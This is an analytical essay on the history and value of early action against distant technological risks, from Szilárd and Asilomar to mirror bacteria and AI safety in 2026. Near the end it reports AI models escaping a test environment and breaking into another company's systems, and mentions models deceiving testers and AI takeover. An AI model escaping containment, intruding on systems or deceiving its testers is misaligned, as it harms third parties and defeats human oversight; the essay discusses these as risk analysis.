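The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The true odds of success are 1 to 9. Successes are six times as likely as failures to be remembered, so the apparent odds are 6 to 9. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so the apparent success rate is the same whether historians remember 60 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, or 6 per cent and 1 per cent.

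The true success rate could be calculated from the apparent one if we knew how much more likely people are to remember a success than a failure, but nobody knows this. If 40 per cent of the known efforts succeeded, the true rate is 40 per cent if people remember successes and failures equally well, 10 per cent if they are six times as likely to remember a success, and about 3 per cent if they are twenty times as likely.

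More searching of the same kind does not solve this. If there were 1,000 efforts instead of 100, the investigator would find 150 cases and still calculate a rate of 40 per cent. The standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the figure, would fall from about 13 percentage points to 4, so she would be more confident in the wrong answer.

Carefully checking the remembered cases does not solve it either. Grace might discover that one of the six remembered successes was really a failure, and the apparent rate would drop to 5 in 15. That rate would be more accurate, but it would still leave out the 4 successes and 81 failures that nobody remembers.

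This distortion can affect a comparison between two types of effort less than it affects a success rate. Suppose efforts with the six features succeed 10 per cent of the time, and efforts without them 20 per cent. If there were 100 of each, and people remembered 60 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures in both groups, the record would contain 6 successes and 9 failures with the features, and 12 successes and 8 failures without. Both apparent success rates are far too high, but the odds of success are 2.25 times as high without the features as with them, both in the record and in reality. Medical researchers rely on the same fact when they compare people who have a disease with people who do not.

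This gives some support to Sinick and Muehlhauser's 2013 view that they could learn from the differences between successes and failures without calculating a rate. The comparison works only if the features do not affect which cases people remember, and here they probably do. A lone scientist who was right when his colleagues were not worried makes a better story than a committee that dealt with a familiar problem. If historians remembered 90 per cent of the successes with the six features, the record would contain 9 of them beside the 9 failures. The odds of success would then look only 1.5 times as high without the features as with them, and the features would seem less of a handicap than they are.

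### Efforts that left little trace

Efforts to prevent harms that never happened are especially easy to overlook. A danger may fail to appear because it was never real or because somebody prevented it, and the two can look the same afterwards. For example, if someone persuades a factory to change a dangerous design before the first accident, there may be no visible sign later that they did.

So successes could be harder to remember than failures. If people remembered 5 per cent of the successes in the example and 10 per cent of the failures, a true success rate of 10 per cent would look like about 5 per cent. This seems unlikely for the efforts on the AI Impacts list, which involve some of the most famous scientists of the twentieth century, but it could be true of early action in general.

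Grace raised a related possibility in her Asilomar report. A large protest may depend on a small group that organised it, a smaller one that gathered the evidence, and one person who first convinced some friends that the subject was worth looking into. Historians will tend to date the response from when the protest became visible, and may conclude that nobody acts until a threat is close. Grace looked for such early work behind Asilomar and found none aimed at recombinant DNA, but that is a single episode, and she described her search as moderate.

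Failed efforts are forgotten for simpler reasons. Historians are interested in the War Office's refusal of Szilárd's patent because of what he did later. An inventor with a different worry might have received a similar letter in the same year and never mentioned it again, and nobody would have any reason to open the file.

An investigator also needs to know about risks that people foresaw and left alone. Suppose half of the risks on which people acted early still ended in disaster. That would be a good record if 80 per cent of similar risks ended in disaster when people did nothing, but if only 50 per cent did, the efforts may have achieved nothing. The list can't be used for this comparison because every entry is about someone who did something, even if they only wrote a book.

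### The meeting at Lake Como

Inaction can disappear from the historical record, as a 1972 meeting about AI shows. Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, from 11 to 15 June to discuss threats to humanity from machines with intelligence comparable to a person's. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives that historians had not previously explored.

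Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who by then directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, spent nearly two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it. The participants included John McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, and researchers from Stanford, IBM and Xerox. Only Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, had no background in the field.

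Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He asked when machines would approach the intelligence of adult humans, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". An outline by Cordell Green of Stanford lists the dangers the group discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values. Governments could use the technology for surveillance and persuasion, and countries might enter "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

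The group did very little about this list. McCarthy said it was too early to speculate. In a conclusion they all signed, the participants acknowledged increasingly important social consequences but proposed no action, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that the others showed rather little support for it. He then tried and failed to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

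Green and Michie did propose some responses. In an outline, Green suggested that the state could monitor and control access to large databases, and that researchers could write programs capable of understanding other programs. In November 1972 Michie recommended procedures for auditing computer programs. But Powell found no sign that the group was willing to change the course of its own research, and Michie could not get the others to keep working on the subject. The meeting is best described as a case in which people foresaw a risk and Michie then tried but failed to start work on it.

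Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim 1972 was too early. A government-backed report by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British funds away from work like Michie's. Michie had first proposed a meeting entirely about threats, with a title about the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker. By the time the meeting took place, its title referred to social implications and its agenda included benefits. The timing fits Powell's explanation, but she says only that the Lighthill report might have influenced Michie's priorities. McCarthy had a different reason for waiting. He expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972, and there is no obvious reason to doubt his sincerity.

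Waiting may also have been more reasonable than it looks. Powell thinks many of the group's predictions came true, but through neural networks, which the participants had not considered. They were working on symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, and researchers later largely abandoned it. A technical safeguard for the programs of 1972 might have been useless, although rules about auditing or access to data depend much less on how a machine works.

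Asilomar took place less than three years later and became famous. Powell knew of only one earlier historical account that mentioned the Lake Como meeting, by Margaret Boden, who wrongly reported that McCarthy had refused to attend. If a meeting of leading researchers at a foundation's Italian villa can be nearly forgotten, we should expect to know very little about engineers who worried privately about a distant danger and then went back to work.

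### What a few chosen cases can show

A case chosen for its success can still prove that something is possible. Grace's Asilomar report shows that scientists raised the alarm about their own field without being asked to look for hazards, and that their colleagues then stopped the experiments without being officially compelled to. This is a counterexample to the claim that scientists never do this, however Grace came to study the case.

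But neither episode she studied is a clear success with all six features, which is the example that would matter most to MIRI. The patent failed, and Asilomar lacked two features. The secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940 comes closest, but by then Szilárd was trying to affect a war that was imminent or already under way.

Selected cases can also show how an effort worked. Breit could stop American papers from being published in 1940 because journal editors cooperated, and Dworkin's talk about legal liability alarmed the scientists at Asilomar. These explanations rest on letters and recollections from people involved in each episode, so they do not require a representative sample. Learning how often editors cooperate, or how often a lawyer's warning changes anyone's mind, would require one.

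The project was probably most successful at correcting popular stories. Grace showed that Asilomar was not an example of long-range foresight and that Szilárd's patent had not kept the bomb from Germany. These corrections required only good evidence about each case.

She wrote that a single data point "may be valuable when we have few", which is true if it is drawn at random. If the true success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, our best estimate is 50 per cent, and one success raises it to 67. Once we have seen ten successes and ten failures, another success raises the estimate only from 50 to 52 per cent. But a famous success is not a random draw. If we were almost certain to hear about at least one success whether the rate was 2 per cent or 50, we learn little from hearing about one except that the rate is not zero.

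### A sample that would avoid the bias

A better study would begin with records people made before they knew the outcome. Applications to research foundations are a good example, because foundations file them whether the project succeeds, fails or never begins. A search of the Rockefeller Foundation's files for the early 1970s could have found the Lake Como meeting, which historians had almost entirely overlooked. Secret patents and letters to scientific journals would also work. One of MIRI's readers had proposed a similar search in 2013.

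The investigators would choose a period long enough ago for most outcomes to be known, such as 1920 to 1970, and publish their rules before opening any files. They would then draw documents at random and keep every one in which somebody predicted a serious technological danger at least fifteen years away, whether or not anybody acted on the prediction. To avoid counting one story many times, they would take at most one effort from each episode, so they could include Szilárd's patent or his letter but not both.

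One team would judge the six features, using only documents written before the outcome, with names removed where possible. A second team would find out what happened and judge the forecast separately from the effort's immediate aim and final effect. Two people should score each case independently. Cases whose outcome nobody can establish should stay in the published total, because dropping them would favour efforts with well-documented endings.

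This would take a lot of work. If the true success rate is about 10 per cent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes around 140 independent efforts. If only one document in fifty describes a suitable effort, the investigators would have to read about 7,000 documents. At ten minutes each, the reading would take nearly 1,200 hours, and they would still have to investigate the outcomes. By comparison, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked briefly at 20 leads in 10 to 20 hours.

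Even this sample would miss people who never wrote their worries down, and it would contain too many who knew how to approach a foundation. The investigators could roughly estimate how many efforts they were missing by searching two separate archives. Suppose they find 40 efforts in one and 30 in the other, with 6 appearing in both. The second archive then holds 6 of the first archive's 40, or 15 per cent. If it holds the same share of all efforts, its 30 are 15 per cent of a total of about 200. The two archives together contain only 64, so about 136 would still be missing. The true number would probably be higher, because well-connected people tend to leave papers in more than one place.

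## Later searches for cases, after 2016

The searches that followed the 2016 list took much less work than a random sample from archives would have, and they relied on cases that somebody could remember or find online. The broadest was AI Impacts' survey, published in April 2020. Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, was looking for "prescient actions", meaning specific efforts to deal with a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback.

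### The survey of prescient actions

Korzekwa and his colleagues searched the internet, asked friends and offered a bounty for promising leads. Their twenty leads were a mix of people, single actions and threats. They included Clair Patterson, who fought against leaded petrol, and the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

Korzekwa spent about thirty minutes on each case and rated it from 0 to 10 on the six features and on the severity of the threat. Higher ratings meant a closer resemblance to work on AI risk, so an effort with plenty of feedback got a low rating for feedback. He also rated Szilárd and Asilomar for comparison. He gave up on one lead, a 2006 conference on cryptography, after 45 minutes because he could not find enough information.

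He then took a weighted average in which lead time had a weight of 20 out of 44, feedback 10, complexity 5, novelty 3, and scientific concern, specificity and severity 2 each. A formula converted years of warning into a rating, giving 2.75 for no warning, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty.

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Szilárd (for comparison) | 7.24 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, software to protect encryption from quantum computers | 6.80 |
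| Nordic Gene Bank, geomagnetic storms and the Fukushima nuclear plant | 6.74 each |
| Asilomar (for comparison) | 5.70 |
| The Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 |
| Policy reforms in nineteenth-century England | 3.89 |
| Clair Patterson | 3.74 |
| The "missile gap" between the United States and Russia | 3.22 |

AI Impacts found no clear example of a prescient action. It ruled out the bottom four cases because people were responding to a problem they thought they already had and the main obstacles were political. Preparations for a religious apocalypse and Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* were closer to AI risk in some ways, but the forecasts behind them were poor and looked only five to ten years ahead. Antibiotic resistance and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed the most promising cases for further research.

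The exact order of the cases means little. Korzekwa also made low and high estimates, and the high estimates were on average 80 per cent above the low ones. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score.

AI Impacts reported that the cases fell furthest short of AI risk on feedback and lead time, with the average case losing 1.35 points on each. The loss on lead time is mostly due to that criterion's weight, which is 20/44 of the total. At that weight, a loss of 1.35 points implies an average rating of about 7, or roughly ten years of warning. Korzekwa acknowledged in a footnote that this was the highest average for any criterion. AI Impacts described the cases as most similar to AI risk in severity, novelty and specificity, but their average ratings on those criteria work out at only about 5.6.

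The finding on feedback is stronger. The average rating was 3.8 and no case got more than 7. Even efforts that seemed to offer little feedback had some. The Swiss army, for example, could learn from other countries' wars while it prepared its mountain fortifications. AI Impacts suggested that feedback might be common enough for people working on AI to expect some too, or that AI risk might be unusual in offering so little. People may also remember recurring problems, such as hurricanes, more easily than problems that could happen only once.

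A weighted average also allows one feature to make up for the lack of another. A case with no warning would not be considered early action, but with full marks on everything else it would score 6.7, higher than fourteen of the nineteen new cases.

The survey reduced some of the bias in the earlier work. It covered subjects far from nuclear weapons, including a fungus that threatens the world's export bananas, and it included bad forecasts and disasters that people failed to prevent. But people could still nominate only the cases they remembered. Fukushima was an obvious candidate after the 2011 disaster, whereas few people would think of a badly protected power station that no tsunami ever reached. One person did all the ratings, and he already knew the outcomes of many of the cases. He also judged some cases by their most specific measures so that he wouldn't miss promising ones, and this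 would have raised their scores.

Korzekwa rated how closely each effort resembled work on AI, not how well the effort worked, so even a perfect list would not have produced a success rate.

### Fleming's warning about penicillin

Three years later, AI Impacts published a full study of the top-scoring new case, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart 2023). Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people might one day buy it in shops and take too little, leaving resistant bacteria alive.

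The survey had dated this warning more than twenty years before the first documented cases of resistance, but Stewart found that researchers had seen resistant infections in clinical trials in 1942, three years before the lecture. On the survey's scale, cutting the lead time from twenty years to none would lower the score for antibiotic resistance by 3.1 points, from 7.11 to about 4.0, close to the bottom of the table.

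Stewart still thought that Fleming had warned of resistance about twenty years before it became a serious problem. By the late 1960s, drug companies were finding fewer new antibiotics, and more than 80 per cent of infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* were resistant. It is reasonable to date the urgent problem to then, but Fleming was predicting that a known problem would grow, which is easier than predicting one that nobody has seen.

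Fleming had to predict correctly that penicillin would become plentiful, that somebody would develop a form patients could swallow, and that patients would misuse it. In 1944 one physician thought resistance was less of a danger with penicillin than with older drugs, because patients could not easily give it to themselves. A commercial oral form appeared in 1951.

Fleming also had far more support than Szilárd did in 1934. When the British government consulted him and three other scientists in 1947, all four warned of very grave dangers from unrestricted sale. Parliament passed the Penicillin Act that year, although one member objected that it was a novel step to control a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. The United States had made antibiotics prescription-only by 1953.

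Then farmers found that antibiotics made animals grow faster. The United States licensed them for animal feed in 1951, and Britain followed in 1953, even though members of Parliament knew about resistance. In 1969 a British government report recommended a partial ban. Stewart judged the early efforts a limited success. Fleming's own effect is especially hard to isolate, because the other three experts would presumably have given the same advice without him. The case is still encouraging about governments, because Parliament restricted a popular drug largely to prevent future harm.

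### What made self-governance succeed

The Center on Long-Term Risk's study of self-governance, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared successful efforts with unsuccessful ones. A summer fellow collected twenty leads on private groups that had tried to limit a technology's harm to outsiders with little government involvement. The fellow spent an hour or two on each and kept six:

- the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940
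- Asilomar
- attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers
- an effort among synthetic biologists
- safety standards among companies that make DNA to order
- an effort in nanotechnology

The fellow compared the cases on five factors: how obvious the danger was, whether the government might step in, how small the field was, whether gatekeepers supported the effort, and whether respected scientists did. The physicists and the Asilomar biologists did best, and both groups had seen events that made the danger believable. The physicists were watching a war, and the biologists had worrying results from recent experiments. The nanotechnology effort had no comparable event and failed.

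Four firms held 80 per cent of the DNA market, and large pharmaceutical companies, which were important customers, pressed manufacturers to screen the orders they received. After the industry had agreed on standards, the US health department published guidance that was weaker than either of the private standards.

Two of the factors favour acting at different times. A field is usually smaller and easier to organise in its early years, but people have also seen the least evidence of danger then. In 1939, Szilárd could write personally to most of the relevant physicists, before the war had alarmed them.

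Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose three efforts succeeded and three failed, and a factor was present in three of the six. By chance alone, those three would be exactly the successes one time in twenty. With five independent factors like this, at least one would match the successes perfectly 23 per cent of the time. The fellow also wanted to know what makes self-governance more likely to occur, but somebody had tried it in every case. Answering that question would require cases in which nobody responded to the danger.

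The fellow suggested that advocates should do more to connect long-term risks from AI with present problems such as privacy and biased algorithms. A reader on the forum objected that the cases show only that people need to find a danger plausible, not that linking it to a smaller problem is the best way to convince them. If anything, the reader argued, the nuclear and biological cases might support talking about dramatic dangers, since those were what people had feared.

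The evidence supports the objection, since the German advance through France did much more to change American physicists' minds in 1940 than any comparison with a milder harm. Another reader thought linking two problems could help when they share a cause, such as the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its decisions, but could put people off if advocates exaggerated the similarity.

### Warning signs

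AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, starts from warning signs, which it defines broadly, using a borrowed definition, as any events that increase concern about a type of existential risk. Heninger also included examples from less extreme dangers. He distinguished warning signs from warning shots, which are global catastrophes that reduce existential risk by making people worry about worse catastrophes, and from fire alarms, which let everyone know that action is due and socially acceptable.

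Heninger listed twelve examples and rated each for its relevance to the problem activists cared about and for the harm it caused. The ratings suggest that policy depends on more than the number of deaths. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 hurt nobody, and he rated its relevance to genetically modified crops as low. European opposition to those crops nevertheless rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, and national bans followed. Covid-19 had killed millions by 2023, but the possibility that it had escaped from a laboratory had produced no significant policy change.

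These examples do not show how often a warning sign leads to action. Heninger chose events that had become important to activists or policy, so his examples leave out accidents that drew little notice. Several explanations could also fit the same event. For example, he linked both mad cow disease and Dolly to European opposition to modified crops.

The page shifts attention from whether one person can foresee a danger to how others respond to signs of it. Foresight can help with that response. Scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer before measurements in the 1980s revealed the hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. People who already understood the danger could explain what the measurements meant. A forecast can therefore be useful even if hardly anyone acts on it at first, but only if a sign appears while there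 is still time to respond.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A recent warning concerns a danger that might give no such sign until it is too late. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

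In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. They thought making one would take at least a decade and large investments. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* sets out their reasoning. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients than an ordinary one, but viruses and predators might be unable to attack it. If it infected people, animals or plants, their immune systems might fail to recognise it, and most existing antibiotics would probably have little effect. Mirror-image antibiotics would be easier to make than the bacterium, but they would be much less effective without help from the immune system.

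Two of the scientists who gave the warning, the synthetic biologists Adamala and Glass, recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working towards a mirror cell themselves around 2018. They now oppose such work unless compelling evidence shows that mirror bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks.

The ratings below use the survey's scale and are at least as subjective as Korzekwa's.

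| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 8 | No known organism is built this way, though invasive species and engineered microbes are partial precedents |
| Low scientific concern | 2 | Leading researchers in the field gave the warning |
| Complex prediction | 8 | The bacterium must be possible to build, survive outside a laboratory and cause serious disease |
| Specificity of solution | 8 | A ban on creating mirror organisms has little other use, though screening DNA orders does |
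| Low feedback | 7 | Nobody can fully test the danger without making the organism, but scientists can study its components |
| Early action | 7.1 | The scientists expected at least ten years of warning |

With 10 for severity, these ratings give a score of about 7.2, almost the same as Szilárd's. Changing the rating for feedback from 7 to 4 would lower the score to 6.5. The case meets Sinick's requirement of ten years' warning but not clearly Grace's fifteen, because "at least a decade" could mean ten years or fifteen. Like Asilomar, it also falls short because scientific concern was not low. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, these researchers raised the alarm long before the feared experiment was possible.

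Their warning has critics. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a scientist named Perrin thought the discussion had paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the many available drugs. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article on kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers raised a different uncertainty, since reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from immune systems but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

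The essay *Mirror Life*, published on the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar, objects that people have repeatedly called for bans on new technologies, only for the benefits to arrive and the disasters not to. Asilomar fits that pattern, but the ozone layer was damaged, and precautions may have prevented some of the disasters that never happened. The argument is also much stronger for mirror molecules than for mirror bacteria. Doctors already treat dialysis patients with a drug made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, whereas Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that most accounts find little potential benefit in the bacteria.

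### What governments and scientists have done so far

Nearly 100 experts signed an appeal on mirror life at the February 2025 Asilomar meeting, according to ECOticias. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the appeal's central condition, that nobody should create mirror life until research gives convincing evidence that the danger is not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist he was disappointed that he had not seen an immediate moratorium.

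The US National Academies held a workshop on the science of mirror life and possible controls on it at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board recommended setting up a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

The strongest government measure so far came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban is in a footnote to a policy on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. The government acknowledged that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern.

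The Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) explains that the policy was a response to older worries about laboratory accidents, which Covid-19 had intensified. The biggest practical success of the mirror-life warning may therefore owe a good deal to the pandemic. The Covid-19 entry on the 2023 page of warning signs is out of date, since a significant change in policy eventually followed.

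The details of the American ban are still unsettled. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy should take effect in mid-November, but funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. In a report carried by 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. According to the same report, no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

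Scientists agree much less about how to regulate the steps that lead to a mirror bacterium, because many of the same techniques also produce useful molecules. Gérard Escher argued at a 2026 debate in Geneva for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). The Straits Times article proposes closer scrutiny as research moves towards an organism that can copy itself. Scientists discussed the subject again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. There is no binding global ban.

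### Recording the case before its outcome

A historian can record this effort now, before its outcome is known, which was impossible with Szilárd or Asilomar. The case is therefore not selected for its outcome, and hindsight bias is easier to avoid. It is still not a random sample, because 38 prominent scientists writing in *Science* get far more attention than an unknown engineer with a similar worry.

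The forecast about timing will be fairly easy to check. If somebody makes a mirror bacterium before December 2034, the scientists were wrong to expect it to take at least ten years. Related fields have already made progress. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell made from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. They showed that they could combine parts into something much more like a living cell, though it was not mirror life.

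The forecast of harm may never be tested directly, since the scientists hope that nobody will create the bacteria. If nobody has by 2050, the warning may have worked, the technical problems may have been too hard, or researchers may have lost interest because the bacteria offered so few benefits. An investigator could better distinguish these explanations by asking laboratories and funders now which projects they have dropped and why. The investigator could start with Adamala and Glass, who had been working towards a mirror cell before they called for a halt.

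## What the findings imply for acting on AI risk

MIRI began its historical research to find out whether work on AI could be useful decades before the danger arrived. A sceptic can use the same history to argue that such work is mostly wasted. Szilárd's patent relied on nuclear reactions that do not work, and the researchers who met at Lake Como were thinking about programs that follow explicit rules, an approach their field later largely abandoned. Anyone who had designed safeguards for those reactions or programs would probably have had to start again.

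### The case for waiting

Ord made a general version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in July 2014. He wrote that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to reduce it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have been a better use of her time, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

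Several moderate doubts can together reduce the value of early work to about a tenth of that of later work. Suppose an early project has an even chance of addressing the right risk, of taking the right approach, and of being something others would not have done anyway. It is then worth an eighth as much as later work free of those doubts. If better tools would also let a later researcher finish in two-thirds of the time, the early project is worth a twelfth as much.

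The risk of waiting is that the danger arrives first. If later work is k times as valuable as work done now, and p is the chance that it comes too late, waiting is better on average when

k(1 − p) > 1

If later work is ten times as valuable, which is Ord's figure, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 90 per cent. If it is only twice as valuable, the threshold is 50 per cent. In 2014 Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so on his figures a researcher could safely put off specific work for a decade.

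The case studies support the claim that people misjudge what form a distant danger will take. They give less reassurance that there will be enough time to act later. Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie less than three months before the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and he spent much of that time persuading colleagues.

### What a thin record can show

A defender of early work can reply that hardly anyone has tried it, so the lack of famous successes is very weak evidence about its odds. AI Impacts' 2020 survey, which found no clear example, fits this view.

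This is a good answer to someone who claims that history proves the work hopeless. But it assumes that attempts really were rare, and the nearly forgotten meeting at Lake Como is a reason to doubt that. An uninformative record is also no reason for optimism. Someone who thought MIRI's research had a 1 per cent chance of helping could reasonably still think so after reading these studies.

### Work that is useful under many outcomes

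Ord thought that people should start, well before the danger was close, on work that would still be useful if they had misjudged the risk, such as finding out which problems deserved attention, improving their own skills and organisations, and recruiting others. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, political influence and trained people are also easier to redirect than a technical result.

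Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, since the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most. Asilomar fits that timescale, with 23 months between the moratorium letter and the final NIH guidelines.

He also made an exception for specific research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or keeps a movement together. One could defend MIRI's mathematics on those grounds even if no one ever used the results.

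The historical cases modestly support broad preparation. Szilárd thought about chain reactions for years and gained only a short lead over Fermi, but better laboratory habits after Asilomar were useful against natural germs. The story of the Indian think tank would be much stronger evidence if anyone could confirm it.

Work on AI has attracted more people. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recalled that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Some of this growth would presumably have happened anyway once AI became a large industry, and it has not necessarily made anyone safer.

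Ord now worries that people already working on AI risk neglect slow projects. He gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without that possibility. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI transforms the world first. But he also thinks direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which can make it especially valuable today.

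### The six features in 2015 and 2026

When Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work in 2015, nobody had built a large language model like today's. The table shows her description of AI alongside the situation in late 2026.

| Feature | AI in 2015, according to Grace | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | High, with unfamiliar outcomes such as total unemployment or government by non-humans | Still high, though AI agents have now broken out of test environments |
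| Low scientific concern | Largely present, since AI researchers rarely led the work and experts' public positions were mixed | Largely gone, since chief scientists at leading companies have signed a public warning |
| Complex prediction | Yes, the arguments were speculative | Yes for a takeover by AI, less so for agents that exceed their instructions |
| Specificity of solution | Mixed | Mixed, since better computer security is useful anyway but delaying a model may not be |
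| Low feedback | Yes, with no strong example of a useful intermediate measure | Much more feedback about present systems, little about far more capable ones |
| Early action | Yes, most efforts looked at least fifteen years ahead | Doubtful for new efforts, since many forecasts are shorter |

The best evidence of concern among scientists is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total is weak evidence of opinion across the field because 533 of the signatures came from Anthropic employees and nobody counted the people who declined to sign.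 Still, leading AI researchers were now warning about their own work, as molecular biologists had in 1974.

The expected danger is also closer, partly because time has passed. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. In March 2026 his own median was 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. The definitions differ, but the date hardly moved in twelve years. Other forecasts changed much more. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an edition of Ord's essay, includes a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five within a five-year period.

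Ord is very uncertain about his own date. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100, and in an interview with Wiblin in the summer of 2026 he could not rule out nine months. He thinks the danger will more likely than not arrive before 2041, which is Grace's threshold of fifteen years counted from 2026. Work that began in 2013 still counts as early action because the threshold depends on what people expected then. But by his estimate, work that starts twelve years from now has an even chance of being too late, so it would have to be more than twice as valuable as work that starts now to justify the delay.

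Developers can now get feedback by studying how AI systems behave. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers can examine how that happened and test whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. But a safeguard that works on these models might fail on a model that can deceive its testers.

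Grace had looked for something measurable that was closely tied to the danger, as carbon dioxide is to climate change. OpenAI proposed a candidate on 30 November. According to the Chinese edition of UA.News, the company wants to publish figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A larger problem is that perplexity might show that a model is becoming more capable without showing whether people can control it.

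The situation in AI now resembles Asilomar much more than it did when Grace wrote. Prominent scientists are worried about work that is already under way, so 2026 is a good time to test whether scientists in that position will restrain themselves.

### Voluntary restraint

In 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked other biologists for a moratorium on particular experiments, and everyone complied. The letter of July 2026 had about a hundred times as many signatories, but they asked for much less. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means AI systems taking over the work of designing better ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*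 notes that the signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause.

An AI company might prefer that everyone slow down, but if it slows alone, it loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in this prisoner's dilemma. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Building the means to verify one takes time, so starting early could matter even if nobody yet knows when a slowdown will be necessary.

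The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wanted the companies to act sooner. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work.

Anthropic had already given up a pledge under competitive pressure. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

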